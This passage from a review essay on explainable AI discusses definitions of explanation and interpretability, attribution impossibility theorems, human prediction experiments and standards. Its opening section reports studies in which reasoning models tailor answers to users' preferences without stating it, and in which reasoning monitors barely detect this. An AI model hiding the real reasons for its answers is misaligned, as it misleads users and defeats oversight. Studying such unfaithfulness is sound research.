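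Mentioning a hint is also a low standard. A model can note that a user is conservative and then argue for a conservative position without ever stating that it chose the position for that reason. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer. They gave 15 models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about someone's preferences. If c is the share of answers that follow the preference, and v is the share of those in which the reasoning states the decision to follow it, then

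unstated influence = c(1 − v)

The information came either in the user's message or through a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. For every model, unstated influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came through a tool. All the models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they read a summary of it. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

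Gema and colleagues then asked another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect the tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seeing the stated reasoning as well as the answers raised its score by at most 0.019 when the preference came from the user, and by no detectable amount when it came through a tool.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar problems with ordinary questions. Models gave justifications for answers that came from a systematic bias, or took illogical shortcuts. Models that write long reasoning did this less than others, but still did it.

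Researchers disagree about what these experiments measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is fair if the text leaves out one influence and reports others correctly, but less convincing if the omitted hint decided the answer. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of the reasoning affected the final answer in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. When the question contained a cue, in most cases no step mattered, even if one mentioned the cue. Such a step can still be a true report, just as a lender's letter can state the real grounds for a refusal without having caused it. But it would be a mistake to read the text as the process that produced the answer.

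Outside such experiments, researchers rarely know the true cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for it by editing the prompt. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which suggests that the names caused the mistake. They call the explanations they collect often compelling but probably partly wrong in many cases, so they base their evaluations only on the measured effects of the edits. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a similar doubt about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, because a sentence can identify an internal state and still misdescribe what that state does.

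### A false reason under each definition

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. A researcher adds the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and the model switches to C and writes a chemical argument for it that never mentions the professor. Without the line, it goes back to B. The five definitions lead to different verdicts on the argument:

- For Montavon and colleagues, it is not an explanation, because it leaves out the part of the input that contributed most. Words from the question that it does cite may have contributed too, but they are only part of the collection.
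- For Gilpin and colleagues, it is an explanation with poor completeness. Anyone who believed it would expect the model to answer C without the professor's line.
- Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording, it qualifies if people can understand it. It would fail their counterfactual simulation, since a reader asked how to get the answer B would not think of deleting the line.
- For Lipton, it is a text explanation of the misleading kind he warned about, and resembles the reasons people give for decisions they made on other grounds.
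- For Miller, it has the form of an answer to a why-question, but it fits his description of a justification better, because it argues that C is a good answer without showing how the model reached it.

Whether to call the argument a bad explanation or no explanation is partly a question of terminology. It matters more whether a definition gives the reader a reason to object to the argument. Doshi-Velez and Kim's sentence gives no such reason without their tests, and Miller's footnote gives none if the reader finds the chemistry likely.

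### Explanations that are true but selective

Martens and colleagues list seven faults that can make explanations harmful, including unfaithfulness and cherry-picking. In their example of cherry-picking, a bank tells an applicant that she would have received a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. This is true, but the bank deliberately withholds that she would also have received it if she had been a man. They warn that such explanations can lead to wrong decisions, manipulation and concealed discrimination. Full disclosure also has risks, since a card company that explains why it flagged a payment may teach fraudsters what to avoid. Their cases are mostly invented, so they show how the harm could arise but not how often it does.

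Miller has trouble objecting to cherry-picking because he holds that a good explainer selects one or two causes out of many, and the bank did that too. He can answer that the selection should depend on the explainee's question and on what she already knows, whereas the bank chose what suited itself. But an explainer whose goal is persuasion, which Miller allows in some cases, cannot use this answer. Under Montavon and colleagues' definition, an explanation must include all the contributing features, so the bank could not leave out her sex.

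## Whether an explanation must let people predict the model

An accurate explanation of one decision may not help people predict the next. Doshi-Velez and Kim use forward and counterfactual simulation to test whether people can anticipate a model's outputs, and Gilpin and colleagues include anticipation in their definition of completeness. Montavon and colleagues define an explanation as the features that contributed to a decision the model has already made, without requiring that it help people predict other decisions.

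### Reading the loan scores as predictions

For the refused applicant, with an income score of 3 and a savings score of 2, simple Taylor decomposition gives a relevance of 3 to income and 0 to savings. If the lender told her this, she would probably ignore her savings, although raising that score to 4 would get her the loan. She could also take the relevance of 3 to mean that her output would have been 0 without her income, but with an income score of 0 it would still have been 2.

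The relevance scores still divide her 3 points correctly and mislead her only about larger changes. Pixel-flipping would not reveal the problem with savings, because it removes features and never increases them.

Another method would not necessarily help. Her Shapley values are (2, 1), but other lenders' rules can produce the same values. Suppose that each lender below approves anyone whose output is at least 4:

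| Lender's function | Shapley values at (3, 2) | If income rises to 4 | If savings rises to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x1, x2) | (2, 1) | 4, approved | 4, approved |
| ⅔ · x1 + ½ · x2 | (2, 1) | 3.67, refused | 4, approved |
| max(0, x1 − 1) + ½ · min(x2, 2) | (2, 1) | 4, approved | 3, refused |

An applicant who knows only her Shapley values can't tell which of these lenders she is dealing with, so she can't tell which score to raise.

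### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem arises for a large class of methods and models. Let Φⱼ(f, x) be the relevance score that a method gives to feature j when model f receives input x. The method compares x with a baseline, which may be a single input or a whole distribution of inputs. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

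- **Conservation** (which the paper calls completeness): the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline, Σⱼ Φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)].
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

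The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

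Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near x and any number φ, the class contains a model that behaves that way near x and for which feature j's score is exactly φ. The score alone therefore doesn't rule out any way the model might respond to changes in the feature.

A score can satisfy conservation without letting people predict how the model will respond to a change in input. Suppose a lender considers only income, which can take any value from 0 to 4, and the baseline is 0. With one feature, conservation fixes the score at f(3) − f(0) for an applicant with an income of 3. If f(x) = x, the score is 3. The score is also 3 if f(x) rises as 2x until income reaches 2, then falls as 6 − x. But a small rise in income would help the applicant under the first function and hurt her under the second.

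Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on guessing. A user sees the relevance scores and has to decide which of two behaviours, g₀ or g₁, the model has near x. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that behave like g₀, and the sensitivity the lowest among all models that behave like g₁. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. No user can do better, because there are always two models that behave differently but have identical scores, and the user has to treat them alike.

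### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods describe correctly. It also does not apply to plain gradients, which reliably show whether the output responds to a small enough change in the input. As stated, it requires continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for features with more than a few discrete values. The theorem treats a method as a function of the model's input-output behaviour, so it does not cover LRP either. LRP can give different scores to two networks with the same behaviour, which is hardly an advantage.

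The most serious limitation is that specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, so a method might fail on contrived models but work on the ones people train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, including one of credit approvals. They tested whether relevance scores could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The methods can therefore fail on trained models too, at least for these two tasks.

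They recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations of the model. In their example, about 20,000 are enough to detect with over 90 per cent sensitivity whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. For the loan, a program would need only eight evaluations to try every change to one of the applicant's two scores.

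Later work qualifies the theorem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from the set of models that a user considers possible. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the predictions that the remaining models could make on a random sample of inputs more than the original prediction alone does. SHAP is uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the function's slope and curvature are small.

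Their result also applies to counterfactual explanations, such as telling the applicant that a savings score of 4 would have been enough. With whole-number scores, the applicant learns the decision for one of the 25 pairs. If the scores could take any value, the applicant would learn it for one of infinitely many pairs. Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model is. For example, the lender could add that a higher score never counts against anyone. The applicant could then infer that scores of (4, 4) would also lead to approval.

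*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, but that scores for groups of features can succeed.

Scientists often average a feature's SHAP scores over their data and drop the feature from the model if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can go wrong. A feature's score may be zero for every real case even though the model depends on it, because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. If researchers first shuffle each column of the data separately, a small average does justify dropping the feature. This helps a scientist who wants a simpler model, but it does not tell an applicant what to change.

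### Early experiments with people

The theorem concerns a user who makes the best possible use of the scores. Real people may do worse, or may do better with other kinds of explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports early experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw it either with its weights shown or as a black box. On ordinary apartments, every version gave the same predictions.

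People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, even though a linear model with visible weights is as transparent as a model can be. Seeing all of a model's weights may therefore not help people predict its output, even when there are only eight.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better pricing decisions. People followed the simple, transparent model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although they would have done better on average by copying either one. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment when a note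 pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted the people who saw the weights.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations of more complex models. They collected 2,166 responses from students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. They predicted first without explanations and then with them, so that any improvement could be attributed to the explanations. The researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so that students could not succeed just by guessing the correct label.

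Only two of the five methods produced clear gains:

- LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent.
- Explanations that showed a typical similar case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points, from an average of 63 per cent.

Combining several methods in one explanation did not clearly help, although students rated the combination highly. Their ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. However, the study was small, with margins of error often around 10 points, so it could easily have missed modest benefits.

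Hase and Bansal also changed the counterfactual test by showing students an altered input and having them predict the new output. This is easier to run with many people than the version Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed, in which people say how to change an input. Researchers now use both versions. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) asks people to change one feature themselves, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) asks for a prediction on a changed input.

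In the loan example, an applicant who hears only about her income can pass the original test, but she will probably fail the newer one if the experimenters ask what would happen with a savings score of 4.

### Experiments from 2026

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how correct a heatmap must be for people to learn from it. The researchers showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. There was no AI, and the class depended on whether a hidden stretch of the line contained an added peak or valley. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that decided the class, but for some participants the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it only partly covered that stretch. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

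| Overlap between heatmap and deciding region | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell between 100 and 85 per cent overlap, but the drop was too uncertain to count as a real difference. Below 85 per cent, accuracy was close to chance and hardly changed. Even with a perfectly placed heatmap, some people did no better than guessing, though others did very well. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

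The fully correct heatmaps met Montavon and colleagues' definition because they marked the features that determined the decision. But they did not show what to look for in those features. Participants had to discover for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered, and most failed to say so. The task was invented, so participants could not rely on what they already knew, and the results may not apply to familiar subjects such as photographs or loans.

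Language models can explain their answers in words, and these explanations might be easier to apply to new cases. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

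In the human results, the explanations improved accuracy only slightly overall, and accuracy fell slightly for one of the seven kinds of altered question. Hong and Roth's conclusion that the explanations consistently improved accuracy is therefore too strong for these results. The rise in confidence is more striking, and it could be harmful if people act on predictions that are barely better than before. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how it would answer a question about police officers.

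Other researchers have language models make the predictions instead of people. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model it evaluated, self-explanations helped a second model predict the first one's answers. It also found evidence that the explanations contain information about the model that an outside observer could not supply. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predicting models, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After the Qwen models were specially trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but harmed the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

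Karvonen and colleagues think different tasks may account for the conflict. In any case, these results are weak evidence about people. Hong and Roth found that a language model's predictions matched their volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. Language models also gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did.

### When explanation methods disagree

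Someone who wants to predict a model may first have to choose between conflicting explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy pushed the model towards refusal according to one method and away from it according to another.

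The data scientists rarely minded if the numbers differed, since methods use different scales. They cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest takes the k most important features according to explanations A and B and calculates

agreement = (number of features in both lists) / k

For the loan, LRP gives (2, 1) on the tutorial's network and (1, 2) on the second. With k = 1, the agreement between these two results is 0. Simple Taylor decomposition gives (3, 0), which agrees perfectly with the first result because both rank income first. But the applicant could not learn from either result that a savings score of 4 is enough. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that their results will help people predict the model.

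Krishna and colleagues found that six explanation methods often disagreed across four real data sets. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some instability may be unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that, when features are closely correlated, a ranking of features must give up faithfulness, stability or another desirable property. Suppose nearly every applicant with a high income score also had a high savings score. A lender could train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on savings. If the ranking was faithful to the model in use, it would change when the lender switched models.

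### How many papers test explanations on people

Experiments with people could help to settle such disagreements, but they are rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned an evaluation with people in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, had done one.

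This is probably an undercount, because the search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "user interview" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. It would also miss any paper that mentioned its experiment only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. The share depends on which papers one counts, but by either figure most researchers do not check whether their explanations help anyone.

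Many existing evaluations would not show whether people can predict a model. Some of the 128 papers only asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, and thirteen did not report how many people took part.

### What a failed simulation test shows

When people cannot predict a model from an explanation, the explanation may be unfaithful, but their failure alone does not show that it is. Baer and colleagues, who knew what determined each class, found that badly placed heatmaps made people's predictions worse, but that many people also failed with heatmaps that were exactly right.

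A flawed test may also hide an explanation's benefit. In Hase and Bansal's forward simulations, students could not look back at the explained examples while making predictions, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. A test can also be too easy. Some of Hong and Roth's altered questions were so close to the originals that people could succeed by assuming GPT-4 would give the same answer again. Comparing people's performance with and without the explanation helps to expose such problems, but it can't show whether different questions would have given a different result.

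Finally, the explanation may have been meant for a purpose other than predicting the model. An engineer who sees that a horse classifier responded to a copyright tag has learned something useful about that decision, even if she can't predict how the classifier will label the next photograph. Yang and colleagues expect a self-driving car's engineers to want fuller explanations than its drivers, so a single simulation test would not be a fair measure of both kinds of explanation.

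Success in a simulation test is also not enough to show that someone has an explanation. A person with a list of all 25 pairs of scores and their decisions could look up the answer to every question about the lender's behaviour without noticing that the larger score determines the decision. The participants who predicted Baer and colleagues' imaginary AI correctly but described the wrong pattern may have been in a similar position.

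Requiring every explanation to let people predict the model is therefore too strict, and the loan example does not refute Montavon and colleagues' definition. But an explanation that someone will use to choose an action must let them predict the effects of that action. Relevance scores of (3, 0) are a bad answer for an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan next time, even if they accurately divide up the points she already has. If she instead wants to contest the refusal because the lender recorded her income incorrectly, she needs to know that it used her income, which the scores show.

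## Whether interpretability and explainability are the same, and whether one definition is needed

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict a model without deciding whether the test measures interpretability or explainability. The five texts relate these two words in five different ways:

- Miller treats them as synonyms.
- Doshi-Velez and Kim define only interpretability, partly as the ability to explain.
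- Lipton makes post-hoc explanation one branch of interpretability and transparency the other.
- Gilpin and colleagues make explainability the stronger property, because an explainable model has to be complete as well as interpretable.
- Montavon and colleagues apply the words to different things. People interpret a concept, such as the class "boat", and explain a single decision.

Gilpin and colleagues hold that a model can be interpretable without being explainable. Miller uses the two words to mean the same thing, which rules this out. Gilpin and colleagues also hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, but under Montavon and colleagues' definitions, someone could explain a decision about one photograph without interpreting the class "boat".

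Some of this conflict is only verbal. Gilpin and colleagues call a description interpretable if people can understand it, even if it is false. Miller's definition requires a person to understand the cause of a decision, which a false description would rarely allow. If each side replaced the disputed word with its definition, they could agree that people sometimes understand a description that is wrong. But Miller would still disagree with Montavon and colleagues about whether a set of relevance scores is an explanation, whatever they called the property of the model.

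### Interpretable models and explained black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin contrasts the two words more sharply than any of the five texts. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) quotes her 2019 definitions. An interpretable model is "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with known facts about its subject, such as that a higher income should never count against a borrower. An explainable model is a black box with a second model built to explain it. Rudin wants developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) summarises her view that post-hoc explanations can be unreliable because they do not match what the original model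 computes, and that they often lack the detail to show what it is doing.

The lender could easily follow this advice by replacing its network with the one-sentence rule, but developers of language models cannot. Although Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible, they accept that nobody knows how to build a language model that is interpretable by design.

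Arrieta and colleagues (2020) also associate explainability with post-hoc methods, but they define a system as explainable to a given audience if it provides details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand. A printout of the network may therefore make it explainable to an engineer but not to the refused applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition refers only to "a human" and Miller's to "an observer", so neither specifies who has to understand.

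Suppose the lender uses the network with a million cancelling pairs of neurons, and explains it with the proxy model "approve if income is 4". The definitions then give these verdicts:

| Author | Is the network interpretable? | Is it explainable? |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | To the degree that a person understands the cause of a decision | To the same degree |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Yes, if people can understand the proxy | No separate definition |
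| Lipton | Only post hoc, because the network is not transparent | The proxy is a post-hoc interpretation |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Yes, because people can understand the proxy | Only partly, because the proxy is wrong about four pairs |
| Montavon and colleagues | The proxy interprets the class "approve" | The proxy does not explain any single decision |
| Rudin | No | Yes, because a second model explains it |

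Gilpin et al. and Rudin give almost opposite answers. A regulation requiring "interpretable" models would permit this network under one definition and forbid it under the other.

### How researchers and practitioners use the words

In their review of definitions from the machine learning literature, Graziani and colleagues list six papers that equate interpretability with explainability and eight that distinguish them. The count is uncertain because they place Lipton in the second group but elsewhere say he uses the terms interchangeably.

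Interviews show a similar division. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked on explaining language-processing systems, ten in industry and five at universities. Seven considered the two terms interchangeable. Ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, and ten connected interpretability with its internal workings. At least two people therefore called the terms interchangeable but also gave explainability a distinct meaning. Practitioners used the terms more consistently than academic researchers did. The sample is too small to show how common each usage is, but it shows that even people with experience in the field disagree about the terms.

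Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, counted keywords in definitions from 100 articles. The words "system", "decision", "model", "understand" and "user" were common in definitions of explanation, explainability and explainable AI alike. Definitions of explanation mentioned content such as justifications and alternatives, while those of explainable AI more often mentioned aims such as transparency and trust. Causes are essential to Miller's definition, but "causality" occurred only twice among the definitions of explanation and was not a listed keyword for the other two terms.

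These counts show which subjects the definitions mention, but not what the writers claim about those subjects. The prominence of users is unsurprising, since Zhang and colleagues included only articles that reported studies with real users. Several definitions of explainability contained the word "interpretable", so some writers apparently define one disputed word using the other.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to look for formal definitions in 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method but only 11 per cent formally defined an explainability objective. The 11 per cent figure is rough, because the model's error rate may be about as large. When the researchers checked 25 of its answers, they agreed with 88 per cent of them.

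The 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed reported using 40 methods, which fell into six classes. About a quarter did not know which method to choose, and a similar share were unsure how to set a method's parameters. The researchers blame the lack of definitions, though they also say that people may use different methods because they have different tasks. Ease of implementation influenced the choice of method for 53 per cent of respondents, and rigorous research influenced it for 29 per cent. About three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful. People who had benefited may have been more willing to answer the survey, but the result suggests that practitioners can use explanations without an agreed definition.

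### Definitions from standards bodies

In his report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski argues that interpretability and explainability are distinct requirements. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, usually in technical detail. An interpretation conveys to people what the output means for their goals and for the system's purpose. If a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's program detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

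The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people form several mental representations of the same information at once, some precise and others holding only the gist. People prefer to decide using the least precise one that still makes a meaningful distinction. The refused applicant might therefore want to hear that she needs to earn or save more, while an engineer might want the network's weights and its output of 3.

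Most participants in the interviews by Dhaini and colleagues used "interpretability" for a model's internal workings and associated explainability with its outputs and end users. Broniatowski reverses this usage, with "explanation" for the mechanism and "interpretation" for what users need. A developer asked to build an "explainable" system could produce something quite different depending on which usage she knew.

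Broniatowski's main example also blurs the boundary. An algorithm rejects a rental applicant. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and is therefore a risk, which also suggests what to do about it. The explanation lists the coefficients of a logistic regression and shows that the applicant's total fell below the threshold. But Broniatowski adds that a person might give a "causal explanation", that people without a rental history have no record of paying on time. This is nearly the same as the interpretation.

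The current international specification, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (September 2025), acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. It defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. Like Arrieta and colleagues' definition, this one includes the audience. The specification adds that explainability methods can enable interpretations as well as produce explanations.

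An ISO/IEC draft from March 2025 also defined the results of these activities. In the draft, an explanation is the result of expressing a rationale or a justification so that humans can understand it, and an interpretation is the result of a human understanding either. A rationale is information on which the system based its decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Under these definitions, a lender that defended the refusal by saying that people with similar scores often miss payments could be giving an explanation. Miller would call this only a justification.

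The draft is more helpful on "black box", which it divides into two terms. A closed box reveals only its outputs, while an opaque box does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. If the lender kept its one-sentence rule secret, the rule would be closed but not opaque. The reverse is true of a published network with millions of parameters.

### The argument for a single definition

Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, make the fullest case for a shared terminology. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

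- Researchers who define "explanation" differently are solving different problems, so nobody can compare their results.
- Without an agreed standard, nobody can judge whether a model that its developers call explainable deserves the name.
- A field therefore needs common definitions before it can measure its progress.

Palacio and colleagues support this with the history of adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a model misclassify it. Researchers proposed many defences without clearly defining an attack or what an attacker could know. Others soon showed that many of these defences did not work, and researchers began to demand explicit definitions. Palacio and colleagues also fear that vague legal language could let companies avoid their duty to explain decisions.

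Graziani and colleagues describe a misunderstanding between lawyers and engineers over the word "transparent". EU legislation calls a system transparent if it comes with meaningful information about its logic, while engineers often mean that someone can take the system apart and simulate it. If both groups discussed how transparent a car was, the engineers would think about its pistons and the lawyers about whether the driver knows how to start, stop and steer it.

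The first step of the argument is sound when two methods answer different questions. Relevance scores of (3, 0) and the statement "a savings score of 4 would have been enough" are both true of the refused applicant, so neither refutes the other. But researchers can still test which better helps people predict the lender's decisions, and they don't need a shared definition of "explanation" to count the correct predictions.

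The second step is weaker. While the field still disagreed about definitions, Adebayo and colleagues could test heatmaps, and Hase and Bansal could test whether explanations help people predict a model's output. The history of adversarial attacks also supports a more modest conclusion. Each paper had to specify what its attacker could know and do, but papers about different attackers could still use different assumptions.

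### Arguments against a single definition

Lipton asks only that researchers who call a model interpretable specify what they mean. This would make individual claims testable, but it would not stop researchers from choosing a definition that their method is bound to satisfy. For example, if "explainable" meant that relevance scores add up to the output, the network with a million cancelling pairs would count as explainable under LRP, even though the scores could put nearly all the weight on savings. A researcher's definition therefore also needs to serve a purpose that matters to other people.

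Others think that different purposes need different notions. Rudin thinks interpretability is specific to each domain and cannot have a general definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues want each definition to fit a user and a purpose. The example they follow is the counterfactual explanation, because it has a precise objective, which is to find the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. For the refused applicant, that change is one more point of income. People can test this answer without agreeing on what an explanation is in general. They can also object that an answer doesn't serve its purpose if it requires the applicant to change something she cannot, such as her age.

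Moshkovitz and colleagues also argue that definitions should not wait, even though deep learning succeeded before anyone had a good theory of it. They reason that researchers on explanation have no sign of progress as clear as accuracy was for developers of deep networks. This is a good reason to define success for particular tasks, but it does not require one definition for every task.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it only as a means to another end, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. In her view, they can pursue these ends directly, and they overlook other solutions when they treat a lack of interpretability as the problem.

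Her argument works well when people can measure the goal. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender refuses women more often than men can compare the rates and may not need to look inside the model. The argument works less well for goals that nobody can fully formalise, the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. It also leaves out people who want the reason itself. A refused applicant may accept that the lender's decisions are accurate and fair on average and still want to know why it refused her.

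The case for a single definition is strongest in law, where a company needs to know its obligations to customers. Yet the Court of Justice decided the Austrian credit dispute without choosing between researchers' definitions. A shared definition within a law or standard can be useful even if researchers need several.

### Attempts to unify or replace the terms

Palacio and colleagues looked up "explanation" and "interpretation" in six dictionaries and reference works. Most defined interpretation as a kind of explanation, which would have made Palacio and colleagues' own definitions circular. They avoided this by adopting Wikipedia's account of a philosophical interpretation as an assignment of meaning. They define an explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts" in a way that helps a human understand something related to those facts. The facts are basic quantities, such as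 a network's parameters and gradients. An interpretation then assigns meaning to that description.

In the loan example, the fact could be that the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings. A program explains it by displaying the two numbers. The interpretation is that a slight rise in income would increase the model's output for the applicant, while a slight rise in savings would not. This division is useful because it separates errors in calculation from errors in interpretation. If the applicant concluded that savings could never help her, her interpretation would be wrong even though the numbers were right.

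Palacio and colleagues applied the scheme to LIME, SHAP and MDNet, and concluded that none of them supports causal interpretations. LIME and SHAP start from a model's inputs and predictions, while MDNet, a network that diagnoses bladder cancer and writes a report on the image, produces its explanations from its internal activity. The scheme makes the methods easier to describe side by side, but it does not show which one would help a doctor most.

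They also say that their definition guarantees fidelity, because an explanation starts from undisputed facts and processes them with a well-defined function. This is too optimistic, because an explanation can be faithful to the numbers it starts from and still reveal little about the decision. Guided backpropagation, for example, applies a well-defined function to a network's actual values, but it failed the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues.

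Graziani and colleagues began with an April 2021 workshop of 18 experts from fields including law, sociology and medicine. They took their definition from mathematical logic, where interpreting one theory in another means translating it so that every theorem remains valid. They propose that an AI system is interpretable if people can translate its working principles and outcomes into understandable language "without affecting the validity of the system". The lender's one-sentence rule translates its network's decisions in this way, but the proxy "approve if income is 4" does not. However, they sometimes relax the definition to allow approximations that preserve validity as far as possible, and they set no limit on how much a translation may lose.

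Their taxonomy does not unify the two words either. It treats interpretability as a property of systems and explainability as the branch of research that generates explanations. They also keep separate meanings for some fields. In sociology, for example, AI interpretability must define a relationship of trust between human and machine. They recommend local techniques for achieving interpretability, but their table does not list any of its four families of local techniques as providing interpretability. They say they want to raise awareness of the different meanings rather than impose one taxonomy, and their work is more successful at recording those meanings than at providing a common definition.

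In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes an event or outcome understandable. In this account, an analyst interprets a model and explains it to someone, who then interprets the explanation. Palacio and colleagues had put interpretation only after explanation, so the two attempts at unification differ on the order.

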